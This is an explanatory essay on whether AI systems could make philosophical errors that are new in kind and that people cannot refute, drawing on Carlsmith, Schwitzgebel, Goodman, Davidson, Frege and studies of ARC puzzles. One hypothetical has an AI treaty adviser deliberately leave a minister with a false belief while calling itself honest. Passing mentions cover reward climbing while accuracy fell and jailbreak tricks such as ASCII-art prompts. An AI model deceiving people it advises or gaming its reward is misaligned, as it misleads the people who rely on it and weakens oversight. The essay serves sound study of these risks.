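# Unfamiliar errors in AI reasoning and the detection of false but hard-to-refute philosophies

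## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may not make the same mistakes as people. People have had centuries to learn where other people tend to go wrong, but an AI that reaches its conclusions differently might make errors that nobody has seen before or has practice in noticing. In most fields such errors would eventually come to light, because a badly designed bridge can collapse and a faulty program can crash. Philosophy has no such test, so a mistaken philosophy can keep able followers for generations who have an answer to every objection.

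This topic raises three linked questions. Does a reasoner that works differently from a person make different kinds of errors, or the same kinds in different proportions? If an AI produced a false philosophy that nobody could refute, how could anyone recognise it as false? Could other AI systems help by criticising the AI's arguments, debating them or simply disagreeing? Ordinary philosophical criticism may be enough if AI errors are all of familiar kinds. Otherwise, people need a way to recognise that a philosophy is false without finding the flaw in it. Another AI might find the flaw for them, provided it does not make the same mistake.

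### How developers train a language model

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that at each step of training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and predicts that word. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make better predictions more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Nearly all of a model's early material is therefore human writing, including both good and bad arguments.

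In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model for use. Part of this is further imitation, on examples chosen for the purpose, and the rest is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, and developers adjust the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of such training, distinguishes two sources of reward: a learned judge, which stands in for human preferences, and a program, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer.

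The program is much the simpler of the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that this kind of training makes as small as possible, which in shortened form is:

L = −E[verify(y, y*)] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the correct answer, and "verify" scores y against y*. E is the average over many questions and many attempts. The last term penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the weight of that penalty. The formula needs a y*, or at least a program that can check y without one. The *Guide* lists fields that meet this requirement: mathematics has proof checkers and algebra software, code has unit tests, factual questions have database lookup, and games have a final result. Forecasting also meets it, since events settle a forecast. A checkable subject is a field like these, where someone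 can show that an answer is right or wrong.

Even there, the check can miss errors. A program may pass its tests only because the tests are weak, and Verma reports a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A check on the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of ways to score models, describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematical reasoning which a right-or-wrong reward would accept. So a model could learn steps that no person would take, as long as its answers were right. In mathematics that may be harmless, because the answers are still checked.

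Most subjects have no such check. The same survey finds that reward by automatic checking fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks, because no program can verify the work. Researchers try to extend the method with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. Rubrics help with many tasks, but they cover only the faults their writers thought to include.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar mistake

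The word "unfamiliar" covers three situations, which are not equally worrying. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, starts with the errors people expect from each other. Human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have developed safeguards based on these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, surgical teams count their instruments, and appellate courts review the decisions of lower courts.

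An AI may make a familiar kind of error at an unfamiliar rate. Schneier and Sanders give the example of models answering with a common place name, such as "America", when the question is about somewhere more exotic. People do something similar when they give the first answer that comes to mind, but a model might do it far more often, far less often, or with no sign of doubt. Existing safeguards still apply to such errors, but people have to reconsider where to put them and how strict to make them.

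Other errors are ones that no person would make but that anyone can see, such as a model proposing that cabbages eat goats or an image generator drawing a hand with six fingers. Schneier on Security adds the case of a model that can explain what makes a product profitable but then gets wrong what money is. Better models have since replaced the ones of that time, and particular blunders like these date quickly. They can do real damage when nobody checks the output, but a reader who does check needs no training to catch them.

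The serious case is an error that people would not make and cannot detect. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI that follows "schmonesty", a concept that overlaps heavily with human honesty but doesn't quite match it. The AI also extends the concept to new situations in a slightly inhuman way. In ordinary conversation, honesty and schmonesty recommend the same conduct, so nobody notices a difference. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, offers the example as reassurance, since the two concepts may agree in every case that matters. But he also describes a decision that people could not follow at all, in which a superintelligent AI has to judge whether some interaction with a million bots, through a highly complex data structure, counts as manipulation. If honesty and schmonesty gave different answers there, an AI with orderly reasoning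 and a spotless record would reach the wrong verdict, and no person would be in a position to object.

That example has to be imaginary, because once somebody has identified a mistake in a real AI's reasoning, it is no longer a mistake that no person can see. Experimenters therefore have to use substitutes, such as errors that they know about but their subjects don't. Whether a person can see a mistake is also a matter of degree, since a reader with an hour may miss a flaw that a specialist could find with a year or an AI assistant.

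### Conceptual questions

Hidden errors of this kind are most dangerous where nothing outside the argument can expose them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of critiques scored by experts, calls such questions "conceptual". Roughly, a conceptual question has no realistically accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. This last condition excludes pure matters of taste. The paper's examples include whether utilitarianism is the best theory of ethics, whether humans have free will, and whether the language model GPT-5 is conscious.

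A question can be very hard without being conceptual. Whether a chemical compound causes cancer is an empirical question, however long the studies take. Cooper and colleagues also classify the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when they wrote, as non-conceptual. A proof of such a conjecture might run to millions of lines, but if its author wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, people could know it was sound without reading every line. If an AI produced an argument of that length about free will, no such program could check it.

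Many subjects mix mathematical and conceptual questions. In voting theory, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual one. An AI could make no mistakes on the mathematical questions and be badly wrong on the conceptual ones, and its mathematical record would make its conceptual answers seem more credible than they should.

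The definition leaves open whether a conceptual question has a true answer that people cannot reach or no single true answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog takes the first view of at least some questions, such as whether God exists, which the essay says does not depend on anybody's attitudes. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that much of ethics is different. There may be no objectively correct way to extend human moral practice to, say, medical experiments on pigs, yet people may still care a good deal about extending it in their own way. On that view, an AI makes an ethical error when it reaches a conclusion that people would not endorse on reflection. Calling that conclusion "false" is imprecise, but the practical problem hardly changes, since nobody can look up what people would endorse on reflection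 either.

### False, unrefuted and irrefutable

A claim that is false about the world can still be unrefuted, because that depends only on how the discussion has gone so far. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed a rule which implied that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. The rule was false from the start, but it went unrefuted for 197 years, until Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found in 1966 that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

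It was never irrefutable, because one line of arithmetic could refute it at any time. An irrefutable claim is one that no possible observation or proof could overturn. One example is the idea that the universe came into being five minutes ago, with fossils and memories already in place. If that were true, any evidence of an older past would be part of what appeared five minutes ago. Yet Bentham's Bulldog holds that people plainly know this idea is false, and few would disagree. Irrefutability also doesn't count in a claim's favour, since the claim that the universe began five minutes ago and the claim that it began six minutes ago are equally irrefutable, and at most one of them is true.

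*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with a version of the same gap in AI training, where the available checks can expose a bad answer but cannot certify a good one. It distinguishes the true correctness of an answer, r*, from the observed result of the checks, V. When V = 0, the answer has failed a condition that any correct answer must meet, so r* is very probably 0 as well. When V = 1, we know only that the answer has none of the faults the checks look for. Philosophical objections work in much the same way, so a philosophy that withstands all of them has V = 1 but may still be false.

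How much should that count for? By the ordinary rule of probability, survival multiplies the odds in favour of a philosophy by

P(survives | true) / P(survives | false)

Suppose that a true philosophy always survives criticism and that a false one survives a tenth of the time. Surviving criticism then multiplies the odds that a philosophy is true by ten. But if the philosophy comes from an AI whose errors human critics cannot see, false philosophies survive almost as often as true ones. That factor then falls from ten to nearly one, and the philosophy's unbroken record against human objections is almost no evidence that it is true. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI errors are new in kind, meaning that they arise from a way of reasoning that people do not have.

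Refuting an argument also differs from having reason to disbelieve its conclusion. To refute an argument is to show which premise or step fails. A well-known piece of false algebra starts from a = b. Multiplying by a gives a² = ab, subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², and factoring gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) then leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1. The cancelling is the faulty step, because it divides by zero, but a pupil who never finds it is still right to reject the conclusion. Conversely, finding the bad step in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false, since poor arguments for true claims are common.

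Philosophical arguments seldom reach a conclusion as plainly absurd as 2 = 1, but people can still learn that something is wrong before they learn where. Immanuel Kant gave one argument that the world must have had a beginning, since otherwise an infinite series of years would already have been completed, and an infinite series is never completed. He gave another that the world cannot have had a beginning, since the last moment of empty time before it would then differ from every earlier moment, although nothing exists in empty time to make a difference. Anyone who finds both arguments convincing knows that there is a mistake somewhere. Kant thought that both wrongly apply the idea of time to the universe as a whole. Philosophers can doubt his explanation and still accept that the contradiction needs one.

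### What makes a philosophy more than an opinion

Here, a philosophy is a connected set of claims about knowledge, value or reality that guides many later judgements. An error in one can therefore lead to many wrong judgements. If an AI wrongly believes that a certain treaty dates from 1840, it will get a few sentences about the treaty wrong. If it wrongly believes that only creatures with language can have interests, the mistake will affect its advice on farming, medical research, the care of infants and the treatment of other AIs, and in each area it will look like a separate, well-supported conclusion. A wrong belief about what counts as evidence has even wider effects, because it also changes how the AI weighs objections to that belief.

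Careful reasoning does not necessarily help. Bentham's Bulldog, who is generally hopeful about AI philosophy, concedes that reflection may only make a thinker more coherent, so that one who starts from the wrong place ends up consistent but still wrong. A very consistent thinker will apply a false first principle to every subject it bears on, whereas a muddled one will at least contradict it sometimes.

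Most philosophical mistakes are survivable. As Carlsmith points out, people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether an everyday remark was dishonest. He worries about mistakes that lead a civilisation permanently down the wrong path, for example in early decisions about settling space or governing a world that has highly capable AI. People may hand decisions like these to AIs because the decisions are too complicated for people to weigh, and a philosophical error behind them could then go uncorrected for a very long time.

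## Two views on whether an AI's errors would be new in kind

An AI reaches its conclusions differently from a person, which suggests that it will also make different mistakes. But it learned to reason from human writing, and if its thinking were entirely foreign, it could not explain a philosophy to anyone. Both arguments are good, and it is not obvious how far they conflict.

### Different shortcuts, different mistakes

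Existing safeguards rely on human errors clustering in particular subjects and often coming with an admission of ignorance. In the Schneier on Security essay, Schneier and Sanders reported that the errors of language models in January 2025 were spread more evenly across subjects, and that the models' badly wrong answers were stated as confidently as their correct ones. A reader who checked only the difficult parts of an answer would have missed many of the mistakes.

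How readily a model admits ignorance depends on its training, so later models need not be as overconfident. Even if they aren't, a safeguard designed for one kind of reasoner may not suit another.

Schneier and Sanders also suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, a safeguard that people would not tolerate. This works well against errors that vary between attempts. If a model is wrong on a fifth of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But a model that has learned a slightly wrong concept may give the same wrong answer all five times, and the repetition will make that answer look more reliable.

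In *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) gives a reason to expect such differences to persist as models improve, one that doesn't depend on any particular blunder. The world is too complex for any limited thinker to handle in full, so every thinker has to simplify. A go player, for example, cannot follow every possible continuation of a game and has to rely on rough patterns. There are many ways to simplify a problem, each with its own weaknesses, and there is rarely a single best one. Schwitzgebel expects an AI to simplify differently from a person, and so to make different errors, because its underlying structure is very different.

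His main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at go by four games to one in 2016. Several of its moves struck experts as bizarre, and no skilled human would have played them, yet they helped it win. In the game it lost, it made mistakes that are typical of simple computer programs and that human experts know to avoid.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Schwitzgebel remarks that this weakness might look remarkably stupid from an AI's perspective. People get by partly because they have designed their surroundings to suit their eyes, with headlights, lane markings and evenly coloured roads. Philosophy has similar aids, such as seminars, referees and lists of common fallacies, which all developed in response to the mistakes that human philosophers make.

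Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the idea further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call an intelligence "strange" if it combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. They add that even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. This mix within a domain is especially troublesome for philosophy, because readers usually take a brilliant first chapter as a sign that they can trust the author in the second, and that inference is much weaker with a strange intelligence.

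Schwitzgebel welcomes the prospect of a strange AI philosopher. He thinks philosophy benefits from diverse perspectives, and that such an AI might produce texts no human would write but that prove valuable on careful study. He may well be right, but readers would have to decide for themselves whether such a text was brilliant or mistaken, without anything like the final score that vindicated AlphaGo's odd moves.

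### Honesty, "schmonesty" and grue

Schwitzgebel's argument implies that there will be unfamiliar errors, but he doesn't describe one. Carlsmith comes closer, because he starts from what philosophers do. Much of their work is extending concepts to cases that nobody had considered. A philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test the proposal on someone who reads the right time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has good grounds for it, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. They can then change the definition or give up the intuition. They are aiming for a "reflective equilibrium", in which general principles and judgements about cases fit together as well as possible.

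An AI might start with a slightly different concept than people do, such as schmonesty in place of honesty, or it might extend the right concept by a slightly different method, which Carlsmith calls "schmilosophy". Suppose an AI has exactly the human concept of a promise, but gives a little more weight to simple principles and a little less to intuitions about cases. Nobody will notice the difference when principle and intuition agree, but when they conflict, the AI will sometimes keep a simple rule that people would have given up. Carlsmith notes that it isn't always clear whether a difference lies in the concept or the method, even between human philosophers.

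A difference of this sort could stay hidden. Suppose people call a statement honest only if the speaker is not trying to give the listener a false belief. An AI has learned a similar idea: a statement is "schmonest" if it is true and the listener would not object on hearing how the speaker chose it. A car dealer says that the last owner drove the car only on Sundays, and leaves out that he raced it. This is dishonest, because the dealer wants the buyer to believe that the car has had an easy life. It isn't schmonest either, because the buyer would object on learning why the dealer chose that sentence. As long as people can follow the speaker's reasons, the two ideas apply to the same statements.

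Now suppose the AI is advising a government on a treaty and can predict how a minister will react to each of a million arrangements of the same true facts. To get the treaty signed, it picks an arrangement that leaves the minister with the false belief that the treaty is easy to cancel. It bases this choice on thousands of faint patterns in how the minister reads. An explanation of those patterns would mean nothing to the minister, who would see nothing to object to. The advice is schmonest but dishonest. If asked whether it had been honest, the AI would say yes, and by its own concept it would be correct.

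The AI's past conduct might not have given a warning, for a reason the American philosopher Nelson Goodman explained in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. The claims "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they differ about emeralds first examined after t. Neither claim requires any emerald to change colour. Examining more emeralds before t doesn't help, because each new one supports both claims equally.

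A philosophy's survival is weak evidence that it is true if a false one would have survived as well. Tests of an AI adviser have the same limit. Honesty and schmonesty predict the same results in all familiar cases, so even a million clean tests there don't change the odds between them. Clean tests are still evidence against ordinary lying, so they support "honesty or something very close to it", but they don't show which.

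An obvious reply is that "grue" is an artificial word, since its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that this depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" be the counterpart of "grue", with green and blue exchanged. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, and would find "green" the artificial word. Goodman's own solution was that people rely on "green" because it is "entrenched", meaning that they have a long record of making predictions with it.

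Goodman's solution gives some reason for hope about AI. A language model learns from text in which "green" and "honest" are entrenched, which pushes it strongly towards the human concepts and hardly at all towards grue. But schmonesty is not artificial in the way grue is, since its definition takes one sentence and mentions no date. Part of a model's training also rewards answers that people approve of. That reward depends on whether a listener objects, which is much closer to schmonesty than to honesty, so a model could acquire the wrong concept through ordinary training.

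The AI might also ask people about each unfamiliar case, but Carlsmith gives several reasons why it may be unable to. The case may be too complicated for anyone to understand, or there may be no time. The most awkward possibility is that the answer depends on the wording. If the AI knows that the same person will say yes to one wording and no to another, it has to decide which wording is fair before it can ask, and that is the kind of question it needed help with.

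### An error or only a difference?

The treaty adviser made no mistake by its own standard, so "error" may not be the right word. Carlsmith contrasts ethics with engineers' arguments that a new technology is safe. The technology either turns out to be safe or doesn't, so different alien species might converge on similar ways of reasoning about it. Much of ethics may have no such answer to converge on. Teaching an AI to do ethics would then be more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it physics. Carlsmith thinks that people can still care how an AI extends their concepts, even where no way of extending them is objectively correct.

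Carlsmith suspects that this goes beyond ethics. When science changes its picture of the world, there may be no fact about whether an old concept still applies, only a human tendency to keep using it or drop it. People also extend concepts differently, so "our way" of doing it is a simplification. He treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow as parallel to that of whose wishes it should serve, and leaves both open.

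The worried side faces a difficulty. When a question is less objective, there is less reason to expect an AI to agree with people about it, but it also makes less sense to call the AI's answer false. Someone who thinks ethics is mostly a matter of human custom should expect AIs to disagree with people about ethics often, but to make very few errors in the strict sense.

Even so, the minister in the treaty case is plainly wrong to believe that the treaty is easy to cancel. People who ask an AI to be honest, and hear it agree, also form a false belief about what it will do if its concept of honesty differs from theirs. A difference in concepts can therefore cause ordinary errors in the people who rely on the AI, whichever theory of ethics is correct.

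It also makes the fault harder to locate. Suppose the AI reasons that it may give any advice that is honest, that this advice is honest, and that it may therefore give it. The argument is valid, and if "honest" means schmonest throughout, a critic may search for a false premise and find none. The mistake comes when people read the conclusion in their own sense of "honest". Logicians call this kind of shift in meaning equivocation and have taught students to look for it since Aristotle, but here they would be looking for a second meaning that nobody knew the word had.

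### Why the errors might be familiar

The simplest reason to expect human errors from a language model is that it learns mostly from human writing. In an early test of how far the resemblance can go, Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby gave the language model GPT-3 further training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked both the model and Dennett philosophical questions. The model got a few badly wrong, but experts often couldn't tell its answers from his. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the result shows that a model can write like a philosopher who has published a lot. It is weaker evidence about how a model would handle a question that no philosopher has written about, which is where schmonesty would do its damage.

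Schneier and Sanders likewise concede that some of AI's strange behavior resembles human behavior. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, as it can change people's answers in opinion polls. Models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. Swindlers also use some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is only a joke. Other tricks would not work on people. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing words as pictures made of typed symbols.

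The argument from human writing also has a gap. The text a model learns from records people's conclusions and, at best, the reasons they wrote down. It doesn't record the mental process that produced them, and a model can learn to produce similar text by a different process. The two processes may give very similar results on the sort of thing people have written about but different results elsewhere.

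Reinforcement learning widens the gap between AI and human reasoning because it rewards a result without specifying how the system should reach it. Falk (2025), in *the strangeness of artificial intelligence*, a message to a scholarly mailing list, notes that game-playing systems trained this way, without data from human players, often behave in very non-human ways. He mentions AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft and oddly favored one particular unit. A language model is trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning, so it falls somewhere between a system that only imitates people and AlphaStar. The more its abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less its training on human text guarantees that it will reason as people do.

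One might reply that reinforcement learning does push AIs towards human methods, because it rewards being right. Any reasoner that has to make correct predictions will do better if it avoids contradictions, adjusts its confidence to the evidence and avoids needlessly complicated explanations. People discovered these rules because they work, and an AI under the same pressure should discover them too. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that a lot of philosophy extends this kind of clear reasoning, along with habits that have worked in other fields, such as preferring simplicity. If so, an AI that excelled at mathematics and forecasting would already have most of the tools it needed for philosophy.

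AlphaGo shows the weak point in this reply. Intense pressure to win led it to moves that people avoided. Pressure to succeed favours any method that works, so it produces shared methods only where few methods work. This happens in arithmetic, where almost any departure from the usual rules soon gives wrong answers. But a reasoner that wrongly weighs a simple moral principle against a strong intuition about pigs never faces any consequences. Pressure to be right could give an AI and a human philosopher the same tools and still leave them using the tools differently.

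### What it takes to understand a speaker

A more ambitious argument does not depend on an AI's training. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody could be in a position to judge that another speaker's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

He begins with the problem of understanding a speaker whose language is unknown. Suppose an interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts as true. Whether the speaker accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The interpreter needs to know the beliefs to find out what the words mean, but can learn beliefs of any complexity only through the words.

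Davidson's solution is to assume at the start that the speaker is mostly right. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, the interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. An interpreter who assumed that the speaker was mostly wrong could not begin, because there are endless ways of being wrong and the interpreter would have no basis for choosing among them. Philosophers call this assumption charity. Davidson thinks interpreters have no choice about making it: to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters".

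Charity still allows for mistakes. Davidson imagines two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls are two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to have misjudged the mast's position. In fog, one might conclude that he misjudged it. The friends can work out which it is because they agree about boats, masts and the sea. Without that shared background, there would be no definite mistake to discuss.

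The argument is quite powerful when applied to a language model. A model that can write intelligibly about boats, tax law and chemistry must be right, by human standards, about very many ordinary things. If a philosophy were wrong about nearly everything, nobody could read it as a philosophy.

Davidson also considers whether a chain of translators could lead to something alien. Suppose that English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian then looks beyond human understanding. Davidson asks how the English speakers know that the Saturnians are translating at all. If what the Saturnians said about Plutonian made no sense, the English speakers would begin to doubt their own translation of Saturnian. Someone relying on one AI to explain another's incomprehensible reasoning would have the same doubt about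 the first AI.

One reservation about this reassurance is that Davidson's argument requires agreement in beliefs, and the use of the same words is only weak evidence of that. Davidson gives the example of an official who orders people to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and to talk about states of the body instead. The official cannot tell from the new words whether anyone has obeyed, because people may be using them to express the old ideas. In the same way, an AI can use the word "honest" exactly where a person would expect it and still have a different concept.

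A sceptic may also object that Davidson shows only what people could judge. An AI might be deeply alien without anyone being able to tell, which is what worries people. Davidson would reply that if nobody can interpret an activity, there is no reason to regard it as speech or to attribute complex beliefs to whatever produces it. That reply is controversial as an account of what minds are possible. It is much stronger when applied to an AI's philosophy, which can mislead people only if they understand enough of it to accept it.

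The most serious problem is that charity can hide errors. A charitable interpreter who comes across an odd sentence looks for a reading that makes it true. When the speaker is human, people know that fog, tiredness and wishful thinking cause mistakes, so they know roughly when to stop reinterpreting and conclude that the speaker is wrong. Davidson allows for such mistakes when he tells the interpreter to take account of "explicable error". Nobody yet has a good list of the explicable errors for an AI with unfamiliar shortcuts, so a charitable interpreter may explain away an odd sentence that should have caused alarm.

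### Reasoners with another logic

A creature that rejects human logic is the most extreme test of both views. Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who founded modern logic, described such creatures in 1893 in the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. His opponents held that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work, so beings with different minds might have different laws. On their account, the law of identity means roughly that people cannot help accepting that everything is identical with itself.

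Frege thought that this confused what is true with what people take to be true. The statement that people in 1893 could not regard an object as different from itself is about people and a date, while the statement that every object is identical with itself is about neither. Travis (2023), in *Logic's Rule (Staying in the Zone)*, quotes Frege's comparison of the laws of truth to "boundary stones set in an eternal ground", which our thinking can overstep but not move. If anyone found beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours, Frege would ask who was right, rather than say that their laws held for them and ours for us. He would call their condition "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

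This gives some support to the idea that an AI's error could be new in kind. It also separates logic from the parts of ethics Carlsmith has in mind, because a reasoner that broke a law of logic would be mistaken as well as different. Even a full explanation of how training led an AI to draw an inference would not show that the inference was good.

James Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, finds a dilemma in Frege's discussion of logical aliens. If the aliens really disagree with us, their judgements must contradict ours. Contradiction is a logical relation, so they have to share at least the logic that makes it possible. If their utterances have no logical relation to ours, they are merely making different noises and don't disagree with us at all. In neither case have we found a mind that thinks by a wholly different logic.

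Conant draws a more radical conclusion. If talk of illogical thought makes no sense, then the claim that illogical thought is impossible seems to make no sense either, since it uses the same empty words. *Varieties of Alien Thought* (Sullivan, 2020) disputes Conant's reading of Frege. The dilemma is useful even for readers who do not accept Conant's conclusion.

If an AI denied that things are identical with themselves, readers would quickly notice the error, and if it produced only noises, it would convince nobody. Milder departures from standard logic would not be new. Conant recounts how the American philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam once held that future science might require people to give up any law of logic. Putnam later argued that at least one truth was safe from revision, namely that not every statement is both true and false. Humans have long debated whether to revise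 other laws, so philosophers would know how to argue with an AI that proposed doing so.

So the example of Frege's aliens mostly supports those who expect familiar errors, because an AI with a persuasive philosophy will have to share most of human logic. But such an AI could still make unfamiliar errors of content. Conant quotes Kant's remark that logic can expose errors of form but has no test for errors of content. Someone who believes that all emeralds are grue accepts every law of logic that Frege wrote, and so does an AI that follows schmonesty.

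### Room for a few deep mistakes

Davidson's argument leaves the same possibility open, because it requires a speaker to be right in most matters but doesn't limit how important the exceptions can be. Suppose a model has a million beliefs that people can interpret and is right about all but ten. It easily meets Davidson's requirement, yet the ten might include a false belief about which creatures have interests, or about how much an elegant theory should count against contrary intuitions.

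A good objection to this is that many other beliefs depend on a deep one, so a mistake about what counts as evidence should produce thousands of false beliefs. If the mistake spread to beliefs about rain, boats and the price of bread, the model would be wrong about most things, or at least often enough for people to notice. An AI with a badly mistaken idea of evidence could hardly give good advice on practical matters such as plumbing.

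The objection is sound for deep mistakes that affect everyday life, but not for those that only affect matters people seldom judge for themselves. Schmonesty makes no difference to selling used cars, but a large difference to advice that no minister can see through. A theory of value might agree with common sense about every creature now alive and go wrong only about minds that nobody has built yet. Everyday correction removes the other deep mistakes, so those that survive in a capable AI will tend to be hidden in this way.

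In Goodman's emerald example, a translator who renders "grue" as "green" gets everything right before time t, and Davidson's method reveals no problem. After t, someone digs up a new emerald, which the grue speaker expects to be blue, but it is green. The translator can now say that "grue" never meant green, or that it did and the speaker has a false belief about new emeralds. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force a choice between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs, and Carlsmith's schmonesty can be described in the same two ways. But the emerald's colour at least shows that something was wrong, while an unfamiliar case of honesty has no such observable property to reveal a mistake.

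Both sides can be partly right. The worried side needs a mistake that comes from a way of reasoning people don't have, while Davidson and Frege require that people be able to understand the reasoner. Grue meets both conditions, because nobody sorts emeralds that way but people can easily understand Goodman's definition. An AI's error could likewise come from a foreign way of reasoning and still be easy to explain once somebody had thought of it.

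The hard part of testing whether an AI follows honesty or schmonesty is thinking of schmonesty, because an examiner needs the idea to invent a case in which the two differ. Indefinitely many other concepts also agree with honesty in the familiar cases, and a test that rules out one of them may rule out none of the others. Nobody worries much about this with human speakers, because people share bodies, upbringings and a long history of correcting each other, and they mostly extend a word in similar ways. Only experiments on people and models can show how much of that similarity an AI picks up from human text.

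## What comparisons of human and AI mistakes have found

Several studies published between June 2025 and November 2026 compare people's errors with those of language models. Roughly, they find that people and models often make similar kinds of mistakes, but not always on the same questions. Some of the studies' apparent disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of similarity. Two reasoners can be similar in which questions they get wrong, in the wrong answers they give, or in both. For example, two pupils may get the same sum wrong but give different answers because one misread a digit and the other forgot to carry.

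### Wrong answers rebuilt as programs

The most detailed comparison uses visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the first two of the three examples, the least common shape is also the rightmost. The most frequent wrong answer is to colour the rightmost shape red, although the third example contradicts that rule.

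LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, work backwards from a wrong answer like this to a rule that could have produced it. They give a language model the wrong answer and a short program that carries out the correct rule, and the model proposes changes to a few lines that might lead to that answer. The researchers then run the changed program and keep it only if its output matches the wrong grid to within a cell or two. This check filters out bad guesses, so the model's proposals don't have to be reliable. For the puzzle above, one successful change makes the program select the rightmost shape instead of the least common one.

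The human answers came from a collection with more than 1,700 participants. After the researchers removed copied grids and near misses that looked like misclicks, 7,402 wrong attempts remained, and the method found a program for 49.1% of them. It found one for 51.5% to 62.8% of the wrong answers from the language models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort.

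The rebuilt rules were usually too simple. One puzzle requires the solver to find which of eight rotations and reflections makes a small pattern agree with the cells around it. Some people always flipped or turned the pattern in one fixed way, which made fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary. Because the method tends to shorten programs, the researchers also ran it on correct answers as a control. The programs for human errors shrank more than the control did, by 13.9% of the correct program's length on one half of the puzzles and 21.5% on the other. For the models, this difference ranged from 11.9% to 29.3%.

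People and models also settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules account for 20.9% of the human errors that the method could rebuild. For the models, the share ranges from 20.2% in the least accurate set-up to 40.0% in the most accurate. Both groups most often applied the right operation to the wrong feature. For example, they chose a shape by its position rather than its rarity. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both stop searching once a rule seems good enough. GPT-OSS-120B oversimplified less when it had more room to reason, as this explanation would predict.

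The researchers then trained classifiers to judge from a program alone whether a person or a model had made the error. Given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly about 65% to 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They did better on errors from the weaker model set-ups, but on errors from the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, they scored only 57% to 63%, which is not reliably better than guessing. The clues they found were faint. Models more often inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. The classifiers only counted how often each operation occurred, and the test covered just 56 puzzles, so they could easily have missed a subtle difference.

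The order of the examples made a clearer difference. When a person's rule fitted only some of the examples, they were far more often the first ones on the screen than the last (41.0% against 17.0% on one half of the puzzles). GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar pattern, but the other three model set-ups did not, and the rules from one of them tended to fit the last examples. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop early. Or puzzle designers may put the simplest examples first, so that a rule that misses a later exception still fits the early ones. But this would affect people and models equally, so it does not explain why most of the models differed from people.

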